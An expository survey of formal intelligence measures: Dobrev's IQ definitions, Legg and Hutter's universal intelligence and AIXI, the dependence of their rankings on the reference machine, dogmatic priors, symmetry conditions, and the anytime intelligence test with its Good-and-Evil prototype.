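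Dobrev included this in "The IQ of Artificial Intelligence", published in a journal in October 2019. If a move makes the machine crash or run for more than 1,000 steps, the examiner restores the machine to its state before the move and tells the agent that the move was incorrect, and the agent tries another. Dobrev compares the old method to unplugging a computer, which may corrupt the disk and make the computer behave oddly afterwards.

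The test now has 1,000 worlds, a life lasts up to 1,000 games of at most 1,000 moves each, and each machine has 1,000 states. Dobrev also dropped the random options, because what remains on the tape already makes a machine behave differently from one game to the next.

An agent's life ends early if it reaches a position in which every move is incorrect. If the score covered only the games played so far, an agent might have a reason to die early. Suppose a full life is 1,000 games, and an agent has won 60 of the first 100 and expects to lose the rest. It would score 0.6 if it died at once, but only 0.06 if it played to the end. Dobrev therefore counts all the remaining games as losses, so that dying early also gives a score of 0.06.

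The agent also has to finish its games. After 1,000 moves without a result it gets a draw, and after another 1,000 it gets a loss. Because of these penalties, a random player now averages less than 1/2.

Dobrev considered the 2005 machines illogical because they jumped from any command to any other, which programmers call spaghetti code. The new machines are more like ordinary programs, with several tapes and the ability to call subprograms. The examiner generates them by a random procedure that is more likely to choose low-numbered states and tapes, and a machine's weight is the probability that this procedure produces it.

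Only two or three machines in a thousand may be worth using, so Dobrev tests each world by letting a random player live one life in it. He keeps the world only if the player wins at least once, loses at least once and avoids a dead end, with no more than ten penalties for slow play. This test removes the worlds in which no agent can ever win, which had made even 0.7 a doubtful target in 2005. It also removes many worlds in which winning takes skill. If random play wins one game in 100,000, the world has only a 1 percent chance of passing, although an intelligent agent might learn to win there regularly.

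Dobrev's Global IQ is the weighted average over all machines that pass this filter, and his Local IQ is the average over the 1,000 selected worlds. (The printed formula for the Local IQ lacks the division by 1,000, but the text makes clear that it is an average.) He defines an AI as any program whose Local IQ exceeds 0.7 over its first 1,000 games. He calls 0.7 arbitrary and would change it if it turned out to be much lower or higher than a human's IQ.

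But Dobrev explains why a person's IQ on this test would be hard to determine. People don't always respond to the same situation in the same way, and their results depend on how much time they have and how hard they try. They also never start without training, since even a newborn has learned something in the womb.

### An endless life again

The 2019 definition still depends on the length of life. In 2013 Dobrev considered removing this parameter by letting the length of life and the complexity of the worlds grow without limit, but decided against it because the slowest learners would then rank among the cleverest programs. The 2022 definition returns to the idea of an endless life and is meant to avoid this result.

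Dobrev rejects discounting as a solution. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step and equal rewards, the first 90 steps make up 99 percent of the total, so the rest of an endless life counts for only 1 percent. Discounting also encourages agents to put off anything unpleasant, because a penalty of 1 counts as only 0.6 if it comes ten steps later.

In the new definition, the agent receives 1 for the observation "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for anything else. The success of a life is its long-run average reward. On its own, this would make early mistakes irrelevant, so Dobrev gives each life a "grade", which is a list of numbers:

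success, reward in step 1, reward in step 2, reward in step 3, ...

Two lives are ranked by the first place where their lists differ. The long-run average comes first, so the life with the higher average always ranks higher. If the averages are equal, the life with the better first reward ranks higher. If those rewards are equal too, the second rewards are compared, and so on.

A chess program that Dobrev wrote with students shows why speed has to count. It looked three moves ahead and gave the same value to a win in one, two or three moves. When it found a win, it often chose a move that kept the win three moves away instead of moving closer to checkmate. It stopped doing this once a quick win was worth more than a slow one.

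The grade solves this problem but can favor a life with far more negative rewards. Suppose one life begins with a reward of −1 and then receives 1 forever, while a second begins with 1, then receives −1 a million times, and then 1 forever. Both have a long-run average of 1, so their first rewards break the tie and the second life gets the better grade. Dobrev acknowledges that this tie-break amounts to "maximum greed".

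The best policy is the one with the highest expected grade. To calculate expected grades, Dobrev takes all Turing machines with k states that would have produced the agent's history so far, gives them equal weight, and averages the grades the agent can expect. The best grade overall is the limit as k grows. Dobrev then defines AI as any computable policy whose expected grade is close enough to that of the best policy. The measure of closeness reintroduces a discount, because it counts differences in the long-run average in full, in the first reward at half weight, in the second at a quarter, and so on. How close the grades must be remains open, as did the earlier threshold of 0.7.

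### How close this comes to AIXI

The new definition resembles AIXI more than Dobrev's earlier ones did. Both start from an uncomputable best policy, which chooses actions by their average result across all the worlds that fit the history. Dobrev credits Hutter with the first satisfactory formal definition and has only what he calls a "minor remark" about it. He argues that AIXI can't be AI because no program can compute it. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, is a single algorithm, and Dobrev thinks AI should be a whole class of good policies, because a faster program that behaves the same way, or nearly as well, should also count as AI.

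| | Dobrev, 2005 | Dobrev, 2019 | Dobrev, 2022–2025 | Legg and Hutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life | 100 games | 1,000 games | Endless | Endless |
| Score | Average result | Average result | Long-run average, then early rewards | Total reward, at most 1 |
| Worlds | Machines of size 20 | Selected machines with 1,000 states | Machines of every size | All computable worlds |
| Weights | Equal for all machines | Probability of generating the machine | Equal at each size, then a limit | 2^−K |
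| AI is | Any program above 0.7 | Any program above 0.7 | Any computable policy near the best | Not defined; Υ is a scale |

Because a life is endless in Dobrev's definition, it is harder to show that any program satisfies it. A large enough table of replies can come arbitrarily close to the optimal Υ, because very late rewards add almost nothing to that measure. Under Dobrev's definition, any finite table covers only the beginning of a life, which has no effect on the long-run average.

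A best policy may not exist either. Wyeth and Hutter's example of a world in which acting one step later is always better also applies to long-run averages. Suppose an agent that first acts in step t receives a reward of 1 in all later steps except every t-th one, for an average of 1 − 1/t. If this is the only world that fits the history, no policy has the highest success. An agent that always keeps the best future available would wait forever, much like the chess program. Counting early rewards doesn't help, because they matter only when the long-run averages are equal.

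The weights also differ from AIXI's. In Υ, each world has a fixed weight, whereas Dobrev gives all machines with k states equal weight and relies on the earlier argument that more machines produce a simple world than a complex one. But the share of machines confined to a few states shrinks as k grows. With five symbols, the share of machines that stay within five states whatever they read falls from about 3 in a trillion for k = 20 to about 6 in 10^33 for k = 200. This doesn't prove that the preference for simple worlds disappears in the limit, because machines that use more states can also behave simply, but Dobrev doesn't show that it survives.

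Dobrev also describes a program that is meant to satisfy the definition. It first looks for the smallest k for which some machine with k states reproduces its life so far. To keep the search finite, a machine may take at most 1,000 × k steps for each step of life. TD6, the model-building program of 2005, kept only one machine, but this program keeps all those it finds at the smallest size. To choose an action, it compares all sequences of actions over the next h steps in all these models. It ignores differences smaller than a tolerance such as 1/√h, which is 0.1 for h = 100, because looking slightly further ahead could easily reverse them.

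If a model breaks down and stops making predictions, the program treats what follows as unknown and assigns it a reward of −1, the worst possible. Wyeth and Hutter's cautious agent does much the same. Dobrev believes that the program approaches the best policy as h grows, but couldn't prove it. The program is far too slow to run except in extremely simple worlds.

Its speed depends on the language in which it describes worlds. A description without chance has to account for every coin toss, so it soon grows long and still fails at the next toss. Dobrev's second language adds a die to the machine and weights each model by the probability of the throws it needs. A third language adds other agents, who may be friends, foes or random players.

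Dobrev expects all these languages to lead to the same definition of AI, even though the programs based on them differ greatly in speed. For the first two languages, this depends on a claim about rows of zeros and ones. If 60 percent of the digits in a row are ones, the simplest machine that produces the row should continue it with a one 60 percent of the time. This can hold only on average, since the simplest continuation of 01010101 is always 0. Dobrev couldn't prove the claim and suggested testing it by experiment.

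The general claim that no choice of language affects the definition is also unproved, and Dobrev suspects that nobody can prove it. Hutter's two "heaven and hell" worlds, which require opposite first actions, give a reason to doubt it. The best policy favors the world with more weight, and a language that describes the other world more briefly could reverse that choice.

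## How the choice of reference machine changes the ranking

The order in which Υ ranks agents can also depend on the language that describes the worlds. In the earlier example with three worlds, the generalist led 0.425 to 0.2, but exchanging the weights of A and C put it behind, 0.275 to 0.5375. Changing the reference machine can exchange these weights. The first machine ran A on the program 0 and C on the program 110, but another universal machine could run C on 0 and A on 110. The definition of Υ provides no basis for calling either machine more correct.

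### The invariance theorem

By the invariance theorem, a change of machine changes K by at most a constant. If the new machine can imitate the old one using an interpreter program of c bits, K rises by at most c for every world. K falls by at most d, where d is the length in bits of an interpreter that lets the old machine imitate the new one. Each weight can therefore shrink by a factor of at most 2^c or grow by a factor of at most 2^d.

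Legg and Hutter write that this gives their measure some protection, but the protection is weak. One agent's score may shrink by a factor of up to 2^c while another's grows by a factor of up to 2^d, so the theorem guarantees their order only if the first score was more than 2^(c+d) times the second. In the example, complexities change by up to two bits in each direction. The generalist would need more than 16 times the specialist's score for its lead to be guaranteed, and it has about twice. With interpreters of ten bits each, the ratio would have to exceed a million. Few agents' scores are that far apart, since even random play earns half of the possible reward in the alternating world.

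The theorem is more useful for prediction. A Solomonoff predictor makes at most 100 mistakes on a series from a 100-bit program. If another reference machine needs a 50-bit interpreter to run that program, the limit rises to 150, which matters little in a long series. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no such guarantee, because an agent that avoids an action may never find out that it was wrong to avoid it.

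### Equal weights and the no-free-lunch theorem

Weighting all problems equally, to avoid choosing a machine, can make every method score the same. Wolpert and Macready proved in 1997 that all optimization methods perform equally well on average over all finite problems, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version for programs that learn to label examples. If there are ten labels and every possible labeling is equally likely, every method will mislabel 90 percent of new examples on average, which is no better than guessing.

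Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a version for interactive worlds. These worlds have a finite number of states, involve no chance and never return to an earlier state. All worlds with the same number of states have equal weight. In the proof, Hibbard groups together worlds that differ only in the reward for one action in one state. An agent behaves identically in all worlds in a group until it reaches that state, and it can't use what it learns there because the state never recurs. Every reward is therefore equally common at every step, and all agents get the same score.

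Hibbard's proof depends on the ban on repeated states. For example, there are four possible worlds with a single state and two actions, where each action always pays 0 or always pays 1. Across these worlds, an agent that always takes the first action averages 0.5 per step. An agent that tries the first action and switches if it pays nothing averages 0.5 in the first step and 0.75 in every later one. Dobrev's Turing machines can also return to earlier states, so the proof doesn't apply to them even though they have equal weights.

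The philosopher Bruce Edmonds used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes equal weights, whereas their weights are unequal. They accept that another theorem might limit the scores of computable agents, but they know of none. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that the theorem's practical importance depends on how real problems are distributed, and that a preference for simplicity is enough for learning when the data are simple.

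The reply answers Edmonds, but it rules out only equal weights. Both machines in the three-world example weight the worlds unequally and still rank the two agents differently.

### Hibbard's biased machine

In a shorter version of the paper, published in 2009, Hibbard proved that a suitable machine can make almost the whole score depend on any one world. Suppose that world is chess. One starts with an ordinary reference machine and builds a new one, which treats programs as follows:

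| Program | What the new machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Runs chess |
| Between 1 and 20 zeros, then a 1 | Runs forever without producing a world |
| 21 zeros, then a program p | Runs p as the old machine would |

Chess now has a complexity of one bit and a weight of 1/2. All other worlds together have a weight of at most 2^−21, or about one two-millionth. Legg and Hutter ranked Deep Blue below their very simple agent Basic, but on this machine Deep Blue scores far higher than Basic. The invariance theorem still holds, since the 21 zeros are the interpreter for old programs, but even such a short interpreter allows a complete change in what the test measures.

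Hibbard's longer version applies the same method to AIXI. One could list everything AIXI might do in its first n steps and build a world that gives it no reward in those steps but gives another agent the maximum. If this world has half the total weight and most of the reward comes early, the other agent can score higher than AIXI. AIXI is therefore certain to have the highest Υ only if the measure uses the reference machine on which AIXI is based. The scale that Genewein and colleagues describe, with AIXI at the top, also depends on this condition.

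As a remedy, Hibbard proposes writing the worlds in an ordinary programming language with arithmetic, and using numbers for actions and observations. Physics describes our world largely with numbers, and an agent can learn from similar cases if similar numbers usually lead to similar results. The longer version also sets a minimum program length, so that one very short program can't dominate, and a maximum, which leaves a finite number of worlds. An examiner could then give the complex worlds as much weight as the simple ones, or more.

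This narrows the choice, because no ordinary language has a one-bit command for chess. But many languages remain, and they differ in what is easy to write in them. Hibbard's reason for preferring arithmetic is also a judgment about our universe, the kind of judgment Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid by basing the measure on computation alone.

### The dogmatic prior

AIXI's prior, the weights it gives to worlds at the start, also depends on a reference machine. Leike and Hutter show that a bad prior can make AIXI follow almost any rule indefinitely.

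Their method scales down all the weights and gives the freed weight to any one chosen world. Every computable world still has a positive weight, so the prior still counts as universal.

In the earlier example with two buttons and two possible worlds, A and B, AIXI tries red first because this earns 0.633 on average over ten steps, while pressing only blue earns 0.5. We can make AIXI always press blue by changing its prior in two stages.

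The first step is to build a new world that behaves exactly like the old mixture of A and B as long as the agent presses only blue. If the agent ever presses red, it enters what Leike and Hutter call hell, where it gets no reward in that step or any later one.

The second step is to give the new world a weight of 1/2 and multiply the old weights by ε/2, where ε is a small number. With ε = 0.01, the new world is 100 times as likely as the old mixture, so its probability is 99 percent.

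Pressing blue ten times still earns 0.5, because the new world and the old mixture make the same predictions about blue. Trying red now earns nothing with a probability of 99 percent and 0.633 on average otherwise, which gives an expected reward of about 0.006. AIXI therefore presses blue. Both predicted the reward it receives equally well, so the odds don't change. AIXI faces the same choice at the next step and never tries red.

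The general theorem is that for every computable policy and every ε above zero, some universal prior makes AIXI follow the policy as long as the policy's expected future reward, as a share of the maximum, exceeds ε. Under that prior, AIXI expects a reward share below ε from any departure. Leike and Hutter call the prior dogmatic because fear of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology.

For example, the policy might be to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong. An AIXI with the dogmatic prior for this policy would be right a third of the time, while a random guesser would be right half the time. AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own actions, but it never learns what other actions would have led to.

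The new world in this proof imitates the whole mixture, so the proof works only if the mixture counts as a possible world. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) removes this requirement. In its version of the proof, each world is paired with a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy but sends the agent to hell if it deviates. The copy gets much more weight than the original.

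### What follows for the scores

Leike and Hutter derive three results about Υ, using a version with a fixed discount in place of the cap on total reward. In each of them, ε can be as small as one likes:

| Fixed in advance | Chosen afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The measure | AIXI's prior | AIXI scores within ε of the lowest possible score |
| AIXI | The measure's weights | AIXI scores at most ε, and other agents score at least 1 − ε |
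| Any computable policy | The measure's weights | The policy scores within ε of the highest possible score |

The first result comes from taking a computable policy that does about as badly as possible and making AIXI dogmatic about it. The second doesn't need a dogmatic prior. It comes from looking up AIXI's first action and giving nearly all the weight to a world where that action leads to hell and every other first action leads to maximum reward forever. If this world has 99.9 percent of the weight, every agent that chooses its first action without randomness scores either below 0.001 or above 0.999.

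The third result applies even to a policy of doing nothing. The highest possible score may be low in this case, because the weights penalize every alternative without making inaction rewarding.

Another of their priors gives all agents the same score. Suppose a life lasts 100 steps and there are two actions. Every program on the new machine begins with 100 extra bits, one for each step. If a step's bit is 1, the machine replaces the agent's action with the other one. All strings of extra bits count equally, so on average the world receives random actions whatever the agent does. Hibbard had wanted to build a machine on which all agents score almost the same, but Υ counts each world only once, however many programs produce it. He noted that such a machine would be possible if every program counted, as every program does in this construction.

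Hutter's proof that no agent can beat AIXI in one world without doing worse in another is also less impressive than it seemed, because Leike and Hutter showed that the same is true of every policy. To beat a given policy, a rival must act differently from it after some history. Some computable world reproduces that history, then gives the first policy the maximum reward forever and the rival none.

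These proofs show that having the highest Υ means little until someone justifies the choice of machine. They leave open whether AIXI would fail with an ordinary programming language, because they all use specially constructed machines or weights.

### Simple and natural machines

One way to reduce the effect of this choice is to allow only simple reference machines. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the number of states and symbols, and expect that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Such a limit leaves finitely many machines, but nobody has proved that they all produce the same ranking, and counting states and symbols is only one way to measure a machine's simplicity.

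The experimental evidence is limited. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness report sensible results with the first simple reference machine they tried and with minor variants of it, but they call this only one data point.

Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine by using a random process to assign weights to all of them. The process moves from machine to machine, with a higher chance of moving to those for which the current machine has a short interpreter. If the share of time spent on each machine settled to a fixed value, machines that are easy to imitate would have the largest shares, and the shares could serve as natural weights. Müller proved that no stable set of shares exists.

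Hutter had suggested accepting only machines for which a standard machine has a short interpreter. One could also require a short interpreter in the other direction. Leike and Hutter say this only moves the choice to the standard machine. The second requirement also doesn't exclude dogmatic priors, because with ε = 0.01 a dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The first requirement is stricter, since its interpreter has to describe the policy, but a policy of doing nothing can be described very briefly.

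Averaging over many machines doesn't avoid the problem either, because the average depends on the weight given to each machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) concludes that if some class of machines is especially suitable for learning, that class can't allow arbitrary weights.

### Practice and exploration

Another fix is to let agents practice before the test. Hibbard considers scoring an agent only from some later step, since agents need time to learn a new world, but adds that speed of learning is part of intelligence. Practice would help an agent that starts with a poor guess and can correct it from evidence, but not the dogmatic AIXI, which could press blue for a million steps without learning anything about red. It also wouldn't help in a world where the first action leads to heaven or hell, because the fatal mistake would happen during practice.

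Agents could also practice in other worlds before the test. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that some agents do better on Earth than AIXI because they start with knowledge of Earth, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. But the examiner would have to choose the practice worlds, which is much the same problem as choosing the reference machine.

Leike and Hutter prefer to make the agent explore more. They cite BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, whose average shortfall from the best possible result shrinks to zero in every computable world, whichever reference machine it uses. To explore this much, BayesExp takes actions that, by its own estimate, will probably be dangerous or lose it a lot of reward. It may also fall into a trap, after which even the best possible result is poor and therefore easy to match. More exploration makes the agent's long-run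 behavior less dependent on the machine, but it doesn't change the weights in Υ, which still affect the ranking.

### Treating rewards and punishments alike

In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) allow rewards from −1 to 1, so a world can punish an agent. Every world then has a reversed version, in which rewards become equal punishments and punishments become equal rewards. They require a reference machine on which a world and its reversed version have the same complexity.

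Any reference machine can be adapted to meet this condition, given a suitable way of encoding histories. Every program on the new machine starts with one extra bit, which stands for "positive" or "negative". If the bit is positive, the machine runs the rest of the program as the original machine would, and if it is negative, the machine does the same with the signs of all rewards reversed.

Suppose a world pays 0.1 for pressing left and −0.1 for pressing right, and lasts ten steps. One agent always presses left. A learner presses left first, repeats an action that brought a reward, and switches after a punishment. The learner's opposite follows the same rule but seeks punishment:

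| | World | Reversed world | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Learner | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Learner's opposite | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.8 |

If both worlds have a weight of 1/8, the learner gains 0.225 from them, its opposite loses 0.225, and the agent that always presses left scores zero. If the reversed world needed two more bits, its weight would be 1/32, and the agent that always presses left would score about 0.094 by luck. In general, an agent and its opposite have opposite scores when each world has the same weight as its reverse. An agent that ignores its rewards, such as one that ignores all its input, is its own opposite and therefore scores exactly zero.

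This symmetry requirement narrows the choice of machine. An agent that does nothing now scores exactly halfway between the best and worst possible scores, so it can't be nearly the best unless all agents score almost the same. Deep Blue would score zero on any symmetric machine, because it plays to win regardless of the rewards.

But symmetry doesn't settle how to rank agents that do respond to rewards. Hibbard's chess machine also has a symmetric version, which gives chess and reversed chess a weight of 1/4 each. A chess program that used the sign of its rewards to decide whether to play to win or to lose could still get nearly all of the available score.

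One can also bias a symmetric machine against a particular agent. Suppose an agent presses left after a first reward of 0.01 and right after a first punishment of 0.01. One world starts with the reward, then punishes the agent for pressing left and rewards it for pressing right. The reversed world swaps rewards and punishments, so it starts with the punishment, then rewards pressing left and punishes pressing right. The agent does badly in both worlds, and a symmetric machine can give this pair nearly all the weight.

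Alexander and Hutter set a similar condition as an exercise: renaming the actions should not change a world's complexity. "Always left" and "always right" would then have the same score. They also suggest that dependence on the machine could be an advantage, because different machines could measure different kinds of intelligence. A machine on which chess is easy to program would measure chess intelligence. Using different machines in this way is reasonable for special purposes, but it gives up the single ranking that Legg and Hutter wanted.

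### Later theorems

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), Alexander doubted that anyone would prove interesting structural properties of Υ. Alexander thought such a property was unlikely to depend on the specific choices made in defining Υ, and a property that held for any choices would be weak.

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, which Alexander wrote with Hutter and two others, proves several properties that hold for any weights. For example, if an agent tosses a coin at the start of its life to decide which of two other agents to act as from then on, its score is the average of theirs. It therefore can't score lower than the weaker of the two.

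This leads to a further argument for symmetry. An agent could toss the coin to decide whether to act as the learner or as the learner's opposite. This combined agent treats rewards and punishments alike, so it seems reasonable to require that it score zero. Its score is the average of the learner's score and the opposite's score, so if it is zero, those two scores must be equal in size and opposite in sign. Requiring all such combined agents to score zero is therefore enough to ensure full symmetry.

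Another theorem extends the earlier equation between Υ and an agent's value in the mixture ξ to every measure whose weights add up to 1 and whose worlds keep every running total between −1 and 1. An agent's score under such a measure equals its value in a single world, which in effect picks one of the measure's worlds at random at the start, using the weights as probabilities, and then behaves like that world. If the weights from Hibbard's machine were scaled to add up to 1, the world picked would almost always be chess. The theorem shows that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a single world, and that summing over all computable worlds does not by itself make a test broad.

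### Occam's razor as a source of weights

All these repairs keep the assumption that simple worlds should count for more. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome Legg and Hutter's focus on making good decisions in many environments but reject this assumption. They object that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently, and they know of no serious reason to believe that simple worlds or hypotheses are more likely to be true. Simplicity is useful in machine learning, for example to limit computation, but such uses don't require the truth to be simple.

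The charge of vagueness is only partly fair. K is exact once the machine is fixed, but the choice of machine remains vague. The second objection is harder to answer. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests reward a preference for simple explanations. This is a reason to test for that preference, but it doesn't show that agents with high scores would do well in the actual world.

Part of the assumption is unavoidable, because if infinitely many worlds have weights with a finite total, only finitely many can have a weight above any given level. Very complex worlds must therefore count for little. But a finite total doesn't determine how quickly the weights should fall or which worlds should get the most weight. In the 2019 paper, Alexander objects that almost all worlds have a complexity above 100, yet the score depends almost entirely on the worlds with a complexity of 100 or less.

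Dominitz and Manski prefer decision theory, which can begin without any weights. A decision maker lists the possible states of the world and discards every action that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. There may be several reasonable ways to choose among the remaining actions, with no single best one. When the actions are policies and the states are all computable worlds, Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that no policy can be discarded. Comparing policies by their worst results doesn't help either, because one of the worlds never gives any reward and every policy scores zero there.

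## The anytime intelligence test and its trial on people and a learning program

An examiner can use only a limited number of worlds and a limited time in each. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adapted Υ to these limits in their anytime test, which an examiner can stop at any moment and still get a score. The score becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. They intended the test for people, animals and machines of any ability and speed, so it relies on rewards instead of spoken instructions. They developed it by repairing, piece by piece, a simpler method that they explain would work badly: drawing worlds at random with probability 2^−K, stopping each one after a fixed number of steps, and replacing K with something computable.

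### Why a random sample fails

A world with a one-bit program has a weight of 1/2, so it would come up in at least half of all draws. If the examiner discards repeats, the sample becomes little more than a list of worlds in order of complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that about 16 worlds, all with a complexity of 4 or less, would have about 95 percent of the weight. The exact share depends on the reference machine. If 15 of the 16 four-bit strings are programs for different worlds, those worlds have 15/16 of the possible weight, or 94 percent. An agent has very little to learn in worlds with such short programs.

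Giving complex worlds more weight isn't enough to solve this, because a world with a long program can still be easy. Suppose a world has two actions, and only one sequence of 20 actions leads to its complicated part. An agent acting at random has about one chance in a million of getting there, and an agent that doesn't get there sees only a simple world. Another world might behave the same way at every step except steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when a difficult formula determines the reward, so only 10 of its first 1,000 steps are hard.

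In some worlds, good and bad agents get the same result, such as a world that gives the same reward at every step or one that gives rewards at random. The constant-reward world has a very short program, so on many reference machines it would get a lot of weight and waste much of the examiner's time.

### Worlds where actions always matter

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore allow only reward-sensitive worlds. A world is reward-sensitive for n actions if, after every possible sequence of actions, the agent still has two continuations of the same length, at most n steps, that bring different total rewards. The agent may get permanently stuck in one part of the world, but its actions there must still affect its rewards.

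Many board games fail this condition. In draughts, a player can reach positions where every move loses against a good opponent. An examiner could make draughts meet the condition by giving more points for losing in 45 moves than for losing in 25.

A stricter rule would require that the agent can always return to any earlier situation, so that every mistake is reversible. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reject this rule because mistakes in real life often can't be undone, and agents that can undo every mistake have less reason to think ahead.

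Leike and Hutter's proofs about bad reference machines rely on hells, where the agent gets no reward whatever it does. Reward-sensitivity excludes hells, but it could still allow a near-copy in which one action earned 0.001 and every other action earned nothing. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention that an examiner could set a minimum difference between the rewards, but they don't make it part of the definition.

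### Balanced worlds and average rewards

Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward doesn't suit a test of varying length. If the total can't exceed 1, the average over 1,000 steps can't exceed 0.001, and the average approaches zero as the test goes on. Without the cap, positive rewards add up, so even a random agent's total grows with every step.

The anytime test scores an agent by its average reward per step, with rewards from −1 to 1. Every world must be balanced, meaning that an agent acting at random has an expected reward of 0. This excludes worlds where any agent would do well and those where any agent would do badly.

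In one of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's examples, a robot sees three cells, one with a white ball, one with a black ball and one empty, and presses one of three buttons. It earns 1 if the button matches the white ball's cell, −1 if it matches the black ball's, and 0 if it matches the empty cell. The black ball is never in the first cell, and the other four arrangements are equally likely. The white ball is in the first cell in two of them, the second cell in one and the third cell in one.

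| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Press the button under the white ball | 1 |
| Always press button 1 | 0.5 |
| Always press button 2 | −0.25 |
| Always press button 3 | −0.25 |
| Press at random | 0 |

The world is balanced, but this guarantees a score of zero only for random play. A robot that always presses button 1 earns 0.5 without paying attention to anything. Alexander and Hutter's later symmetry condition, which pairs each world with its reverse, gives zero to every agent that ignores its rewards. An examiner could achieve much the same here by shuffling the buttons between tests, since the three policies of always pressing the same button average zero.

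A negative reward doesn't have to be a punishment. An ape could get no fruit for a reward below −1/3, one piece for a reward from −1/3 to 1/3, and two pieces for a higher reward.

### A computable complexity

The C-test measured complexity by Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A world has no total running time, because it can go on forever. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use its slowest response instead:

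Ktmax(μ, n) = the minimum, over all programs p for the world μ, of length(p) + log₂(longest response time of p in the first n steps)

Worlds that would keep an examinee waiting for hours therefore get very little weight. The limit n is needed because some worlds slow down without end. For example, if the reward at step i depends on whether i is a prime number, the calculation takes longer and longer as i grows.

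This complexity is computable, but the calculation is long. With four actions, there are about a trillion different sequences of 20 actions, and the slowest response could come after any of them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that even tic-tac-toe needs about 40 rules in a standard language for describing games, and that finding its shortest description would be hard. They expect examiners to prepare a stock of worlds in advance.

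### Quick and slow examinees

Υ does not account for how long an agent thinks. In the anytime test, each world lasts for a fixed time and the agent can act as often as it likes. Adding up the rewards would favor a very fast agent that was barely better than random, which is another reason to average them.

Using an average also leaves a loophole, because an agent could guess quickly until its average happened to be positive and then do nothing for the rest of the time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore ignore some of the latest rewards of an agent that stops early. If its last action comes a quarter of the way through, only the first quarter of its rewards count.

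This makes the trick harder but doesn't prevent it, because an agent that knows how long the world lasts can still benefit from early luck. Suppose an agent acts once a second in a world that lasts 100 seconds, and its first reward is positive. If it stops after ten actions, a tenth of the time has passed, so only a tenth of its ten rewards counts, which is the first one.

### How the test adapts

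A good test for a chimpanzee would use many simple worlds, and a good test for a mathematician would use fewer and harder ones, with more time in each. If examiners made this choice beforehand, they could not compare the results. The anytime test makes it automatically, by the same rule for everyone. It keeps track of a level of complexity, which starts at 1, and a time per world, which starts at a microsecond, and repeats four steps:

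1. Choose a balanced, reward-sensitive world that the agent hasn't met before, with a complexity no higher than the current level and at most 1 below it. If there are none left, raise the level by 1 and look again.
2. Let the agent act until the time is up, and record its average reward r.
3. Multiply the level by 1 + r/2.
4. Multiply the time by 1.5.

The score is the average of all the recorded rewards. This is why the examiner can stop at any moment: there is always a current average. An invented extract from the middle of a test shows the rule at work:

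| Level | Time | Average reward | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 seconds | 0.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 12 seconds | 0.6 | 13 |
| 13 | 18 seconds | −0.2 | 11.7 |
| 11.7 | 27 seconds | 0.1 | 12.3 |

These four worlds have an average reward of 0.25.

The test changes the level in proportion to the reward in order to discourage cheating. Suppose the level instead rose by a fixed amount after any positive result and fell by the same amount after any negative one. An agent could earn nearly 1 in an easy world, deliberately earn −0.01 in the next to bring the level back down, and repeat this to average about 0.5. Under the actual rule, a reward of 1 raises the level by half and a reward of −2/3 brings it back down, so the two results average only 1/6.

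Starting at a microsecond puts slow examinees at a large disadvantage. The time per world reaches about one second after 34 increases and about a minute after 44. A person who needs four seconds for each action can't do anything in the first 38 worlds and gets 0 in all of them. A 20-minute test has time for 49 complete worlds, so this person would score at most 0.22, even with the maximum in the other 11. A 24-hour test has time for 60 worlds, and the same person would score at most 0.37.

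Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that speed matters less the longer the test runs, but by this calculation its influence fades very slowly. They let an examiner who knows something about the examinee start with a longer time, which again makes results hard to compare. They also offer a version that counts steps instead of seconds. An examinee who does well only in this version is intelligent but slow.

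Another difficulty is that the score doesn't include the complexity level an agent reaches. Suppose a weak agent earns 0.5 in each world up to complexity 10 and nothing in harder ones, while a strong agent does the same up to complexity 1,000. Each success multiplies the level by 1.25, so the weak agent succeeds in 11 worlds and the strong one in 31. After 50 worlds, their scores are 0.11 and 0.31. If the test continues, both scores and the difference between them approach zero.

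Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect real agents to avoid this, because complex worlds contain simple parts. For example, a complex world might behave like one simple world after one action and like another simple world after a different action. An agent that can handle both simple worlds can handle the complex one, and it would earn something at every level. They call this one of their key hypotheses and leave open whether it holds for their computable measure of complexity.

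### Good and Evil

The first trials used a much simpler prototype, which Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*. Each world consists of a few cells joined by one-way arrows, and the agent can follow an arrow or stay where it is. The designers avoided an ordinary grid because people and many animals have a built-in sense of direction that would help them on one.

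Two figures called Good and Evil move through the cells. Both repeat the same list of actions, such as 203210200, where 0 means staying put. The agent gets a positive reward when it is in Good's cell and a negative one when it is in Evil's. A reward lasts only one step, so the agent has to predict where Good will go next. Since Good and Evil follow the same list, a random agent's positive and negative rewards cancel out on average, which makes the world balanced.

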